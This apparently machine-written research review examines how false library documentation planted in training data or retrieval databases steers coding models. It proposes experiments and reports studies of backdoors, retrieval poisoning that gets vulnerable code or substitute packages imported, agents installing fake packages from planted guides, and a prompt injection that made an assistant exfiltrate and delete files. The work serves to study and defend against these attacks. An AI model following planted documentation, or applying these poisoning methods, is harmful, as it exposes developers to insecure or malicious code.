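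In *Poison with Style*, Tran and colleagues first trained a model on the real scripts and the poisoned examples together, and it behaved almost like the original model. About 20,000 of the real scripts were in the trigger style and had ordinary completions, so they competed directly with the poisoned examples. The attack worked when the team trained on the real scripts first and the poisoned examples afterwards. They attribute the earlier failure to too many clean examples overall, but competition within the trigger style would also explain it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the team changed the order of training and not the number of real scripts.

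Qwen2.5-Coder had seen a lot of secure Python in pretraining, but later fine-tuning still made it leave out input checks in 95 percent of triggered cases. An attacker who controls the last stage of training can evidently override what a model has learned about a popular subject. A subject's obscurity may therefore matter less in fine-tuning than in pretraining, where planted and genuine documents are mixed.

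These experiments also leave out the most likely kind of false documentation. The teams mostly planted vulnerable code or harmful commands in languages the model could already write, and most used triggers. None planted a false parameter name or default value for a little-known library and then checked the programs the model wrote using that library.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could invent a library that no model has seen and write 20 false documents about one of its defaults. They would then train copies of a model with 5, 40 or 320 genuine documents that give the true default, adding unrelated code to keep the total size the same. Frequency matching predicts that the copies would assign the false default probabilities of 80, 33 and 6 percent, respectively. If only the number of false documents matters, the three results should be about equal. Varying that number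 would also show whether there is a minimum below which the model learns nothing, and repeating the test in Python and Verilog would show how much knowledge of a common language protects an obscure library.

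## How to measure the weight a model gives to a few sources

When a model gives a false default for Thinlib, researchers cannot tell from the answer alone whether it came from two planted pages, two hundred, or a guess. They can retrain the model on different documents, or estimate each document's contribution from the existing model. They can also measure how much probability the model assigns to true and false answers, or put conflicting documents in its prompt and see which one its answer matches. Only retraining directly shows how a document affected the model during training, but it takes by far the most compute.

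### Retraining with documents added or removed

As in Feldman's measure of memorisation, researchers train one model with a document and another without it, then compare the probability each gives to an answer. Two models trained on identical data also differ somewhat, because their starting weights and the order of the data are random, so researchers have to repeat each comparison many times. *LoRIF* (2026) describes measuring the effect of removing each of 50 examples with 2,550 training runs of the smallest GPT-2 model, 51 for each of 50 random seeds.

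Testing many insertions in one training run takes less compute than testing each in a separate run. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained pairs of same-sized models, with 1 or 8 billion parameters, on 100 or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained only on ordinary web text, while the other was also trained on inserted book passages, biographies and test questions. The team randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. If the models remember the frequent texts better, the reason is therefore repetition and not that those texts were easier to remember.

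The same number of repetitions had a weaker effect on models trained on the larger corpus. This seems to conflict with *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which found that extra clean text made little difference to a backdoor. The Hubble models may have forgotten more because they trained for longer relative to their size, in one case on about 22 times the most efficient amount of text. Forgetting would affect what a model learned from Thinlib's genuine and planted pages alike, so a larger corpus might leave it less sure of both answers without changing which one it favours.

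Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, went further and ran ten unrelated experiments in a single pretraining run of 210 billion tokens. Together the experiments changed 1.8 percent of the data and reproduced five earlier results, including a backdoor planted in pretraining. To check for interference, they briefly trained a partly trained model on the data of one experiment at a time and measured the outcomes of the other nine. They found no significant changes, but warned that experiments aimed at similar behaviours could still affect each other.

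### A grid that would answer the central question

Researchers could run the invented-library test on 16 combinations of genuine and planted documents at once. They would invent 20 libraries for each combination, 320 in all, and mix all the pages into one pretraining corpus. The table shows the probability, in percent, that a model would give the planted default value under frequency matching.

| Genuine documents | 0 planted | 10 planted | 50 planted | 250 planted |
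|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 83 | 96 |
| 100 | 0 | 9 | 33 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The grid needs about 914,000 pages. At 1,000 tokens each, the pages would make up 0.4 percent of a corpus the size of the one Bordt and Pawelczyk used, well below the share they changed. A second run on a larger corpus would test whether unrelated text dilutes the effect. The test for interference would be essential because the libraries resemble one another, and a model might learn from the first hundred that pages about unfamiliar software often disagree.

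Departures from the table are easier to read on a logarithmic scale. If *q* is the probability of the planted value, *k* the number of planted documents and *g* the number of genuine ones, researchers can fit

log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *a* + *b* log *k* − *d* log *g*

to every cell with planted documents. Frequency matching predicts *a* = 0 and *b* = *d* = 1. If only the dose matters, *d* is zero and all the rows look the same. A positive *a* means that each planted page counts for more than one genuine page. With 100 genuine and 50 planted pages, for example, double weight would raise the planted value from 33 to 50 percent. If *b* and *d* are both above 1, the model exaggerates whichever answer is in the majority.

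If there were a minimum dose, the planted value would instead stay near zero in the left-hand columns of every row and then rise steeply. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) gives some reason to expect this. It reports that models can start learning facts abruptly as the proportion of factual text rises, and that the threshold frequency follows a power law in model size. The shape may also change during training, so researchers should test copies of the model saved at several points. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), models asked to compare two entities did well early in training only when the right answer was much more frequent than the other entity. This bias shrank with training but never disappeared.

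The result can depend on the plausibility and style of the pages as well as their number. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on 500 to 40,000 documents asserting a false fact. The models typically came to believe it with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible facts took more. The two default values should therefore be equally plausible, and researchers should swap them in half the libraries. *Formality is Favored* (2024) trained models on contradictory biographies of fictional people and found that they follow the more formal and better-written version, according to *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*.

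A model can memorise accurate documentation without being able to use it. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) trained small models on the interface of cyclopts, a real Python library newer than their training data. After training on three bare listings of each function's parameters, a 4-billion-parameter model had memorised the text but could name the parameter in a given position only 2.7 percent of the time. Adding prose that stated the same order raised this to 31 percent. If the genuine pages were bare listings and the planted ones were tutorials, the grid's results would reflect the difference in format as well as the difference in number.

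The test should also have the model write programs, since its direct answers don't always predict the code it writes. Tian and Rizoiu found a similar inconsistency in models trained on false Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some models no longer repeated the posts' inflated number of arrests but still said that people had been arrested for arson.

Invented libraries unavoidably have less in common with the rest of the web than real libraries do, because nothing else there resembles them as closely as one real library resembles another. Recently released libraries are a useful supplement. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) uses them in place of companies' private code, after checking that the models could recall almost none of their exact function signatures.

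A much smaller experiment already covers the case of one document against one. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained a model on biographies of 2,000 fictional people, half of whom had a second biography naming a different university or employer. They also trained a clean copy without the second biographies. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies grew steadily more certain of an answer until layer 40. The clean copy then became almost fully certain, while the other copy's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, rose towards 1. An even split between two answers has an entropy of one bit, so if the reported values are in bits, this result is close to frequency matching.

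### Estimating influence without retraining

Retraining a commercial model hundreds of times to trace one answer is impractical. Training data attribution instead estimates how much particular training documents contributed to an output, usually by comparing gradients. The gradient of a text describes how a small change in each weight would change the model's loss on that text. If the gradients of a document and an answer point in similar directions, a training step on the document also makes the answer more likely.

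Gradient similarity multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. Influence functions add a correction for the rest of the training data. The score of document *d* for question *q* is

∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*d*),

where ∇*L* is a gradient and *H*, the Hessian, describes how steeply the training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the model can change without fitting its other data much worse. A fact about an obscure library probably lies in such a direction.

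The Hessian of a large model has too many entries to compute, so practical methods approximate it. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four high-end graphics processors. But each speed test covered only 512 training sequences of 512 tokens, or about 260,000 tokens. A pretraining corpus is tens of millions of times larger, so an investigator would first have to narrow down the candidate training data.

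Researchers check these estimates against the results of retraining. A common measure is the linear datamodeling score, described in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026). To compute it, researchers train models on many random subsets of the data, use the attribution scores to predict each model's output on a question, and calculate the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. A score of 1 means the method put the subsets in exactly the right order. Random variation between training runs lowers the score even for a good method, and the paper derives a correction for this.

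In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested methods that follow a document's effect through the later steps of training. They measured the true effect by leaving one example out of one update and repeating the rest of the run unchanged. Existing methods assume a simple update rule called SGD, but developers almost always use a more complicated one, AdamW. The table compares the usual estimate with one that accounts for AdamW, using each estimate's rank correlation with the true effects.

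| Model | Learning rate | Estimate assuming SGD | Estimate for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, further pretraining | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Agreement was better at low learning rates, because the method treats each update as a small step along a straight line. In further tests on small image classifiers, agreement was also better for examples that appeared late in training, since errors accumulate with every later step. The influence of a planted page that appears near the start of a long pretraining run is therefore particularly hard to estimate.

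### Why many copies are harder to trace than one

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, studied a case closer to that of a rare library. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about invented functions, each of which always returned a fixed value. The model could have learned these values only from the training documents, so the team knew which documents an attribution method should find. They varied the number of documents about each function and measured recall. For a function with 50 documents, recall was the share of those documents that the method ranked in its top 50.

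With one document per function, the tracing method TRAK had a recall of about 0.9. With 50 documents per function, TRAK's recall fell below 0.1, and that of the influence-function method EK-FAC fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding unrelated documents phrased like the test questions reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. An attacker who plants 50 differently worded pages would therefore be harder to trace with these methods than one who plants a single page.

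Yu and colleagues found that only a few tokens in a document state the fact, so averaging over the whole document hides their influence. The standard loss makes this worse because a token's gradient is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. A fact the model has learned well therefore leaves almost no signal. They removed this factor and scored each document by its ten most influential tokens, which raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods.

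They then tested the changed loss on an outside collection of facts by deleting the highest-ranked documents and retraining. The largest deletion lowered factual accuracy by 8 percent with the standard TRAK scores and by 40 percent with the changed loss, so the improvement extended beyond the functions they had invented.

Rare subjects are easier to investigate in some ways, because there are few candidate documents and each may have a large effect. Under frequency matching, removing the only planted page about a Thinlib function that has one genuine page lowers the rate of the false answer from 50 percent to zero. Removing one of 20 planted pages about Widelib lowers it only from 0.0500 to 0.0475 percent, and no estimate could distinguish that change from the random differences between training runs.

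Scores for single documents can still mislead on a rare subject. Suppose 60 planted pages compete with Thinlib's 40 genuine ones and the model always gives the majority answer. Removing any one planted page would not change the answer, so each would score zero, but removing 21 would restore the true answer. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, point out more generally that summed document scores do not equal the effect of a group. They add that the effects of removing a document and giving it more weight must be estimated separately. They cite earlier work in which researchers traced toxic output in a small model trained on a billion tokens. Deleting the 10 percent of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10 percent.

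### Searching the training text

A plain text search often does as well as gradient-based methods. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It did well throughout Yu and colleagues' tests because the invented functions had unique names. A library's function names are usually distinctive too, so anyone with the training data could find most pages about Thinlib this way.

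Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reversed the usual procedure by training one version of a small model towards one of its own outputs and another away from it. They then looked for the training passages whose loss differed most between the two versions. To measure the passages' influence, they trained the model on them for one more step. On Wikipedia text, BM25 was better at finding the single most influential passage, while their method was better at finding groups of passages. They also checked their results by retraining models without the top-ranked passages, but only for four samples of literary text.

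Text search fails when the relevant documents share no words with the question. *DATE-LM* (2025) tested attribution after consistently changing the labels in the training data, which broke the overlap in wording. Gradient methods then beat BM25. This could matter if the model had learned a convention from a page about a different library and wrongly applied it to Thinlib.

Researchers can search everything an open model trained on. *OLMoTrace* (2025) takes an answer from one of the OLMo models and finds exact matches in trillions of training tokens, in 4.5 seconds on average. The matches show where the model could have learned a phrase, but they don't show whether it would have answered differently without those pages. Outsiders cannot trace a closed model's answers this way because they cannot search its training data.

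Exact matching works less well for code, because models often rename variables. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found OLMoTrace ineffective for renamed code in passages longer than 15 tokens, since each new name interrupts the match. But a program that calls Thinlib has to keep the library's function and parameter names, so searching for those names should be more reliable than searching for whole blocks of code.

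### The share of probability on the true answer

Neither retraining nor attribution explains why a model might favour the truth when true and false statements are equally common. To study this, Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a false one.

The usual test compares the correct solution with one false solution and counts how often the model assigns the correct one a higher probability. This test is misleading when the false solutions vary. Suppose half of Thinlib's pages give the true default and the other half give ten different false values equally often. A model that merely copies these frequencies assigns a probability of 50 percent to the true value and 5 percent to each false one, so the true value scores higher in every comparison only because it appears more often than any single false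 value.

Krestnikov's measure avoids this by adding up all the false alternatives:

share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + sum of *P*(false) over every possible false answer).

A model that only matched frequencies would put exactly 50 percent on the correct solution, however many forms the errors took. When the errors were random, models with 86 million parameters put 59.0 percent on the correct solution, a real but modest preference. The usual comparison favoured the correct solution in 87.4 percent of pairs. Smaller models showed no preference on this set of problems, but on a second set a preference appeared at 12 million parameters and above.

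The preference for correct solutions persisted when random errors outnumbered them. With four random errors for each correct solution, the correct share was 36 percent, whereas frequency matching would give 20 percent. Against the main coherent errors, where one false rule applied to every problem of a type, models of all sizes showed no preference for the truth. The correct share was 43.5 to 48.8 percent, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50 percent to the false solutions being slightly shorter. Planted pages that all give the same false default resemble these coherent errors much more than they resemble random ones.

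There were exceptions in both directions. One false rule added a fixed number to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. The 86-million-parameter models favored the correct solution over this rule, with a correct share of 55.6 percent, and Krestnikov has not established why. In another test, a visible digit in the problem determined which of several errors appeared. Models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters learned this pattern, and the correct share fell to between 43 and 45 percent. The correct solution was still more probable than the particular error the pattern called for, so the drop may only reflect greater uncertainty in the models' arithmetic.

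The word "compression" in the paper's title refers to an explanation that Krestnikov no longer presents as a finding. It held that models favour whichever set of answers they can describe most briefly, and that a correct method is briefer than a list of random errors. Two experiments had seemed to support it. In one, going from one false rule to two raised the models' success in pairwise comparisons from 47 to 79 percent, but on the new measure the correct share was 47.9 percent before and 47.8 after. In the other, more complicated false rules appeared to lose more probability, but this effect also disappeared once the sum included every false alternative.

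This method takes so little computation that Krestnikov ran part of the work on a personal computer. It requires a complete list of the possible false answers, which is feasible for a parameter with a few allowed values but not for free text. When Krestnikov tried it on Wikipedia paragraphs with one name replaced, the list had about 2,800 alternatives, and even a model trained only on true text gave the correct name just 5.6 percent of the total probability. The measure also scores very small models too low, because they spread probability over answers they have never seen. For a library, researchers should first measure the share in a model trained without planted pages.

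### Preferences among sources in the prompt

When a model looks up documentation, its prompt can contain both a false page and a genuine one. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured how much the name of the source affects which of two statements a model follows. They wrote 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places and products. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, and 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters had to choose between the two versions.

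Each model answered once with no sources named and once with a source attached to each table. The source preference, SP, is the change in the probability of answer A:

SP = *P*(A | tables with sources) − *P*(A | same tables without sources).

If a model chose A 50 percent of the time without sources and 70 percent of the time when A came from a government office and B from a social media user, SP would be 20 percentage points. Subtracting the rate without sources removes any preference the model already had for one of the values. The team also presented every pair in both orders, because models often favour an answer based on its position.

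Government sources ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers, with individual people and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government sources and newspapers to either kind of individual. All 13 favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. Asking a model directly which source is more credible is a less reliable test, because in 38 of 195 comparisons the answer significantly contradicted the preference the model had shown when it chose between tables.

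Repeating the social media user's table reversed the ranking. All the models then preferred it to the government's version, although the second copy had the same author and contained nothing new. The average shift was 30 percentage points. Attributing the two copies to different users produced a shift of 34 points, but naming both users above a single table produced a shift of only 6. The models evidently responded much more to the repeated text than to the number of users named as its source.

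This effect is larger than frequency matching would predict if it applied to prompts. Under frequency matching, doubling the copies of one statement would double its odds, which raises its probability by at most 17 percentage points.

Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The team then trained Gemma 3 4B to answer as it would have done without the repetition. An unchanged copy of the model served as the teacher, and the training minimised

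0.2 × *D*(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(teacher without repetition, student with repetition),

where *D* measures the difference between two sets of answer probabilities. The first part preserves the model's existing preferences, and the second penalises changes caused by repeated text.

Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training reduced the effect of repeating an unattributed table that conflicted with a government one by 79.2 percent, from 45.9 to 9.6 points. The model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the government source. The training had covered only newspapers and individual people, so the improvement carried over to new kinds of source. However, the team trained only one small model and tested it on exact copies. A model might still treat planted pages with different wording as separate evidence.

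The test takes little compute because it needs only answer probabilities from existing models. But the models tested had to choose between two short answers about fictional subjects, without reasoning or writing anything. A coding model may already know something about the library, and it may weigh a vendor's manual against a forum post differently from how it weighs a government office against a social media user. SP also doesn't measure how much weight the same sources had in training.

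### Learning which sources are reliable

Models can also learn during training which sources deserve more weight. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements linking made-up aliases to famous people. A random string marked each statement as coming from one of two sources. The training data also contained questions about the aliases, with answers that always agreed with the first source and always contradicted the second.

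The team then trained the model on new statements from both sources, this time without any questions or answers to check them against. When it later answered questions, the model used the new statements from the reliable source more often. The two marks were only random strings, so the model must have learned the difference in the first stage. The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters, grew with model size, and was stronger when the mark was a more dependable sign of accuracy.

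In pretraining, a web address or the layout of an official manual might work as such a mark, which is one argument for adding provenance labels to training data. The model would then give less weight to a planted page on an unknown site than to a genuine page, and *a* in the grid would be negative. One result that the team could not explain is a reason for caution. When they asked directly whom an alias referred to, the model did better on statements with a completely new mark than on those from the source it had learned was reliable.

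## Retrieval experiments: planted documentation read at answer time

A model that looks up documentation reads only a few pages for each question. To change the answer, an attacker has to get a false page among those few, and the model then has to follow it. The chance of success is

Pr(planted page retrieved) × Pr(model follows it, given that it was retrieved).

Genuine pages can lower either factor, by outranking the planted page so that it never reaches the model, or by appearing beside it and contradicting it.

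### From question to code

*CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) tested a typical system. An embedding model turns every entry in the database into a list of 1,024 numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a developer asks for a function that downloads a log file, for example, the same model converts the question into numbers, and the retriever picks the entries whose lists are closest. A slower model, called a re-ranker, then reads the question together with each entry and scores the entries again. The three highest-scoring entries go into the prompt, and the code model writes the function.

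Like the retriever, the re-ranker scores relevance and not accuracy, so a false page on the right subject can pass both steps.

### A worked example with five retrieved pages

Suppose a developer asks for the default value of a timeout setting, and the retriever keeps five pages. Two of Thinlib's 40 genuine pages answer the question, and 200 of Widelib's 40,000 answer the equivalent question about Widelib. An attacker plants three false pages about each library's setting. We assume pages about the setting always rank above other pages.

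| | Thinlib | Widelib |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine pages that answer the question | 2 | 200 |
| Planted pages | 3 | 3 |
| Planted pages among the five, if all match the question equally well | 3 | 0.07 on average |
| Planted pages among the five, if they match it best | 3 | 3 |

If all the pages match equally well, a search about Thinlib always fills its five places with the library's five relevant pages, three of which are planted. A search about Widelib fills them from 203 pages, three of which are planted, so it retrieves an average of 0.07 planted pages (5 × 3/203), and about 93 percent of searches retrieve none. A single planted page about Thinlib would always be retrieved and would make up a third of the relevant text, while a single planted page about Widelib would be retrieved 2.5 percent of the time.

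Widelib loses this protection if the attacker's pages match the question better than the genuine ones do. The planted pages then take the first three places for both libraries, and the model reads only two of Widelib's 200 genuine pages, whereas training would have used all 200. Having many genuine pages still helps somewhat, because some of them are likely to match any given question closely. A planted page about Thinlib doesn't need to match well because it has so little competition.

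If three of five pages are false and a model gives each answer in proportion to the number of pages supporting it, the probability of the false answer is 60 percent. The true figure could be higher, because repetition strongly swayed models in the experiments on source preference.

### One planted function for each question

The database in CodePoisonRAG held 12,053 genuine functions, all corrected versions of once-vulnerable code. Gadey and colleagues added 85 planted functions, 65 in Java and 20 in C. Each did an ordinary job but contained one of ten types of security weakness and a comment falsely stating that the code was safe. The team then requested code for each of the 85 jobs, and a separate language model judged whether the answer contained the planted weakness.

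The planted functions made up 0.7 percent of the database, but the relevant one was among the top three results for every question. At least a third of the code the model read was therefore vulnerable. The table shows how many of the 85 answers contained the weakness. The last column shows the results when a defence called CodeGuarder added security advice to the prompt.

| Model | No defence | Security advice added |
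|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 | 34 |
| Code Llama 13B | 79 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 | 51 |

Models also write vulnerable code without an attacker's help. When the team replaced the planted functions with harmless counterparts, 25 of Code Llama's 85 answers still contained the weakness in question, so the planted functions added about 54 cases. The effect varied by type of weakness. Vulnerable answers rose from zero to ten in ten C tasks that required checks on user input, but only from three to five in ten Java tasks that involved loading stored objects.

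The false comments contributed little. Without them, the attack still succeeded in 77 cases, so Code Llama was mostly following the code. The experiment is therefore better evidence about planted examples than about false statements in prose.

The control may not have been a fair comparison. In the paper's examples, a planted function differs from the original only in a missing security check. But on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen's answers scored 0.59 against the planted functions and 0.17 against the originals. Nearly identical functions could hardly produce such different scores, so many planted functions probably differed from their originals in other ways. The originals may have been less useful for the task.

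The results also depended on the judge. A second judge model found the weakness in all 85 of Qwen's answers, while the main judge found it in 68.

A more serious limitation is that each question described a job for which the team had planted a function. Rewording the questions barely changed the results, with 78 successes for Code Llama, but the reworded questions still described the same jobs. The team also tried 50 tasks from another benchmark that involved the same types of weakness but did not match any planted function. A planted function reached the top three for eight of them, and the answer contained the weakness in six. This 12 percent rate is a better estimate of the risk to a developer whose request the attacker did not foresee. The estimate may be too low for a small library, because an attacker can foresee most questions about a library with only a dozen functions.

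### Manuals that recommend another package

In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) tested whether altered documentation could make a model import an attacker's package in place of a well-known one. They built databases of code documents in Python, Rust and JavaScript and selected the documents relevant to a target package. They added text to each one meant to raise its rank, along with a comment recommending the attacker's package. They used 80 percent of a set of programming questions to prepare the alterations and the other 20 percent, which came from the same sources, to test them.

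For each question, the model read ten documents. The table shows the average number altered and how often, in percent, four of the models imported the substitute.

| Package imitated | Altered share of database | Altered documents among the ten | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib (Python) | 0.15% | 7.4 | 68 | 10 | 19 | 26 |
| numpy (Python) | 0.17% | 4.8 | 19 | 21 | 3 | 4 |
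| requests (Python) | 0.02% | 5.3 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| rocket (Rust) | 0.10% | 7.2 | 17 | 22 | 6 | 72 |
| scraper (Rust) | 0.27% | 9.4 | 63 | 67 | 47 | 96 |
| moment (JavaScript) | 1.56% | 2.3 | 9 | 12 | 16 | 14 |

According to the paper's abstract, the attack succeeded over 50 percent of the time for popular libraries such as matplotlib. Among the six main target models, that was true only of GPT-4o-mini. The other five imported the substitute for matplotlib in 3 to 27 percent of answers, even though about three-quarters of the documents they read were altered. Some samples were also very small. The rates for the requests library are all multiples of one-eighth, which suggests it had only eight test questions.

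The substitute package's name affected how often models accepted it. Misspelled names did badly, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the models' ability to correct typing errors. Names that suggested a safer or newer version did better. But GPT-4o accepted a package with "malware" in its name in 47 percent of answers.

Ye and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on retrieved documents when its training data covers a subject less. The high rates for scraper fit this idea, since the training data surely contains less about scraper than about numpy. But nearly all the documents retrieved for scraper were altered, compared with about half for numpy, and the substitute names were of different kinds. The comparison cannot show which of these differences was responsible.

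The team varied the number of altered documents for matplotlib, using DeepSeek-V3. The success rate began to rise when about 3 percent of the documents that mentioned matplotlib were altered, or 0.01 percent of the whole database. The abstract gives the 0.01 percent figure, but the 3 percent figure is more useful for comparing libraries. Nobody has tested whether the same threshold applies to our two examples, but if it did, it would be about one page for Thinlib and 1,200 for Widelib.

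Having the model read more documents did not weaken the attack on matplotlib. When the number of retrieved documents rose from five to 20, the average number of altered documents among them rose from 3.6 to 14.9, so their share stayed at around three-quarters. The success rate stayed about the same, at 34 and 36 percent. For numpy, the success rate fell from 12 to 2 percent, although the altered share fell only from 49 to 44 percent.

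The altered documents were tuned to one retriever and ranked lower with others. For pandas, the number of altered documents among the ten retrieved fell from 6.9 to between 1.7 and 3.3 with three other retrievers, and GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 36 percent to between 1 and 30 percent. The lower ranking would matter less for a library with only two relevant pages, because a planted page could rank third and still be read.

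### A documentation service for coding agents

Context Hub is an open service that supplies coding agents with documentation written by volunteers. Mickey Shmueli, a software developer, tested it in March 2026 and published the results in LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*. He wrote two false setup guides, one for the payment company Stripe and one for Plaid, a less widely used service for connecting bank accounts. Each guide included an instruction to install a package that did not exist. He kept the guides off the live service by running a copy on his own computer, and had three Claude models set up a project 40 times with each guide.

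| Percentage of runs | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaid: false package in the code or dependency list | 100 | 53 | 0 |
| Stripe: false package in the code or dependency list | 100 | 35 | 0 |
| Plaid: false package in the project's instructions | 88 | 58 | 0 |
| Stripe: false package in the project's instructions | 90 | 58 | 38 |
| Plaid: warning to the user | 0 | 48 | 75 |
| Stripe: warning to the user | 0 | 48 | 23 |

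Haiku, the smallest of the three, used the false package every time and never warned the user. Opus, the largest, never put the package in the code, but with the Stripe guide it often added the package to a file of standing instructions for the project, which later agents and developers would read. In some runs, Sonnet warned that the package was suspicious but still added it to the project.

Plaid, the less familiar service, was not clearly easier to attack than Stripe. Sonnet used the false package more often for Plaid, but with 40 runs each, the difference could be due to chance. Opus was more cautious about Plaid. Shmueli suggests that Plaid's unfamiliarity may have caused this caution, and that an extra package may have seemed plausible for a product as large as Stripe. He also points out that the two guides differed in structure.

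The test favoured the attacker in other respects. Shmueli instructed the agent to look up the documentation and follow its setup steps, and the false guide was the only one available, as in the worked example with a single retrieved page. He also did not test whether Context Hub's reviewers would have accepted the guides. SC Media reported his comment that the reviewers seemed to put the volume of documentation ahead of security, which he based on how quickly they had approved other contributions. He discloses in the article that he develops LAP, a rival product.

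Context7, a similar service, had a different flaw. Library maintainers could attach custom instructions for AI assistants, and the service passed these on without filtering them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, researchers at Noma Labs used this to make an assistant send out secret files and delete others. They reported the flaw to Upstash, the company behind Context7, on 18 February 2026, and Upstash released a fix five days later. There is no evidence that anyone exploited it.

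NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, classifies the flaw as prompt injection. The planted text was a command rather than false information, so Upstash could respond by filtering the instructions. The Context Hub guides contained both false information about a package and an instruction to edit the project's files. Ye and colleagues also compare their planted comments to indirect prompt injection.

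### The number of genuine pages

None of these experiments varied the number of genuine pages that answered the question while keeping the planted pages the same. CodePoisonRAG used a database of fixed size and does not report how many genuine functions did the same job as each planted one. It also does not make clear whether the harmless original was still in the database to compete with the planted version. The Context Hub test had no competing pages.

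The invented-library test would be easier to run for retrieval than for training because researchers wouldn't have to train a model. They could plant three false pages about one setting alongside 2, 20 or 200 genuine ones, and record how many planted pages the model read and which default it then used. They could also skip the retriever and give the model fixed mixtures, such as one false page with four genuine ones, to separate the two factors in the formula at the start of this section.

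Experimenters should write some planted pages without seeing the test questions and others to match them. If genuine pages protected the library only against the unmatched planted pages, an attacker's knowledge of likely questions would matter more than the library's popularity.

### Would a stronger model notice?

Opus's record in the Context Hub test suggests that better models may solve the problem by themselves. Bagmar and Saraf (2026) give this idea some support in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*. In June 2026 they had coding agents set up Python projects whose documentation contained false or dangerous details. They tested nine combinations of a model and a harness, the program that lets the model run commands. The table totals their results, counting only the runs in which the agent avoided or flagged the problem before installing anything.

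| Problem in the documentation | All nine combinations | Claude Opus 4.8, in two harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 | 60 of 60 |
| Plausible variant of a package name | 217 of 270 | 60 of 60 |
| Package from an unknown server on the same computer | 17 of 90 | 11 of 20 |
| Package from an unknown server on the web | 30 of 90 | 20 of 20 |
| Version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 | 0 of 60 |

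The agents were good at spotting wrong names but much worse at questioning where a package came from. Results also depended on the harness. Opus refused the package from the local server in all 10 runs with Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 runs of a larger test with Copilot CLI. On the web server, Sonnet did better with Copilot CLI, so neither harness was safer in general.

No agent refused to install a package version with a known vulnerability, although the models could describe these vulnerabilities when asked directly. Opus often mentioned the problem, but only after installing the package. By contrast, every agent refused to install an extra package when the instruction came from an error message. The agents seem to trust documentation more than program output, which helps anyone who plants false pages.

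Bagmar and Saraf suggest that the agents caught false names because they had memorised the right ones. All the false names in the test imitated known packages, such as numpy and requests. A model whose training data did not include Thinlib has no correct name to compare with a false one. If it treated every unfamiliar name as suspicious, it would also reject the genuine library.

Knowledge from training can also protect a familiar library by making a model ignore what it reads. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models accurate descriptions of 270 recent changes to well-known Python libraries and asked for code that used the new versions. With only a short description of the change, 43 percent of the programs ran, compared with 66 percent with the full documentation. Some failures came from models using the old function they had learned, and others from mistakes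 in using the new one. The tendency to rely on training caused errors here, but it would help against a false page about numpy, though not about a library the model had learned nothing about.

What a model learned in training does not reliably protect it from misleading documentation, even for familiar libraries. GPT-4o often made mistakes with common cloud functions when Jain and colleagues gave it pages about other functions. A stronger model may also follow documentation more faithfully, which helps when the pages are accurate but makes false ones more harmful.

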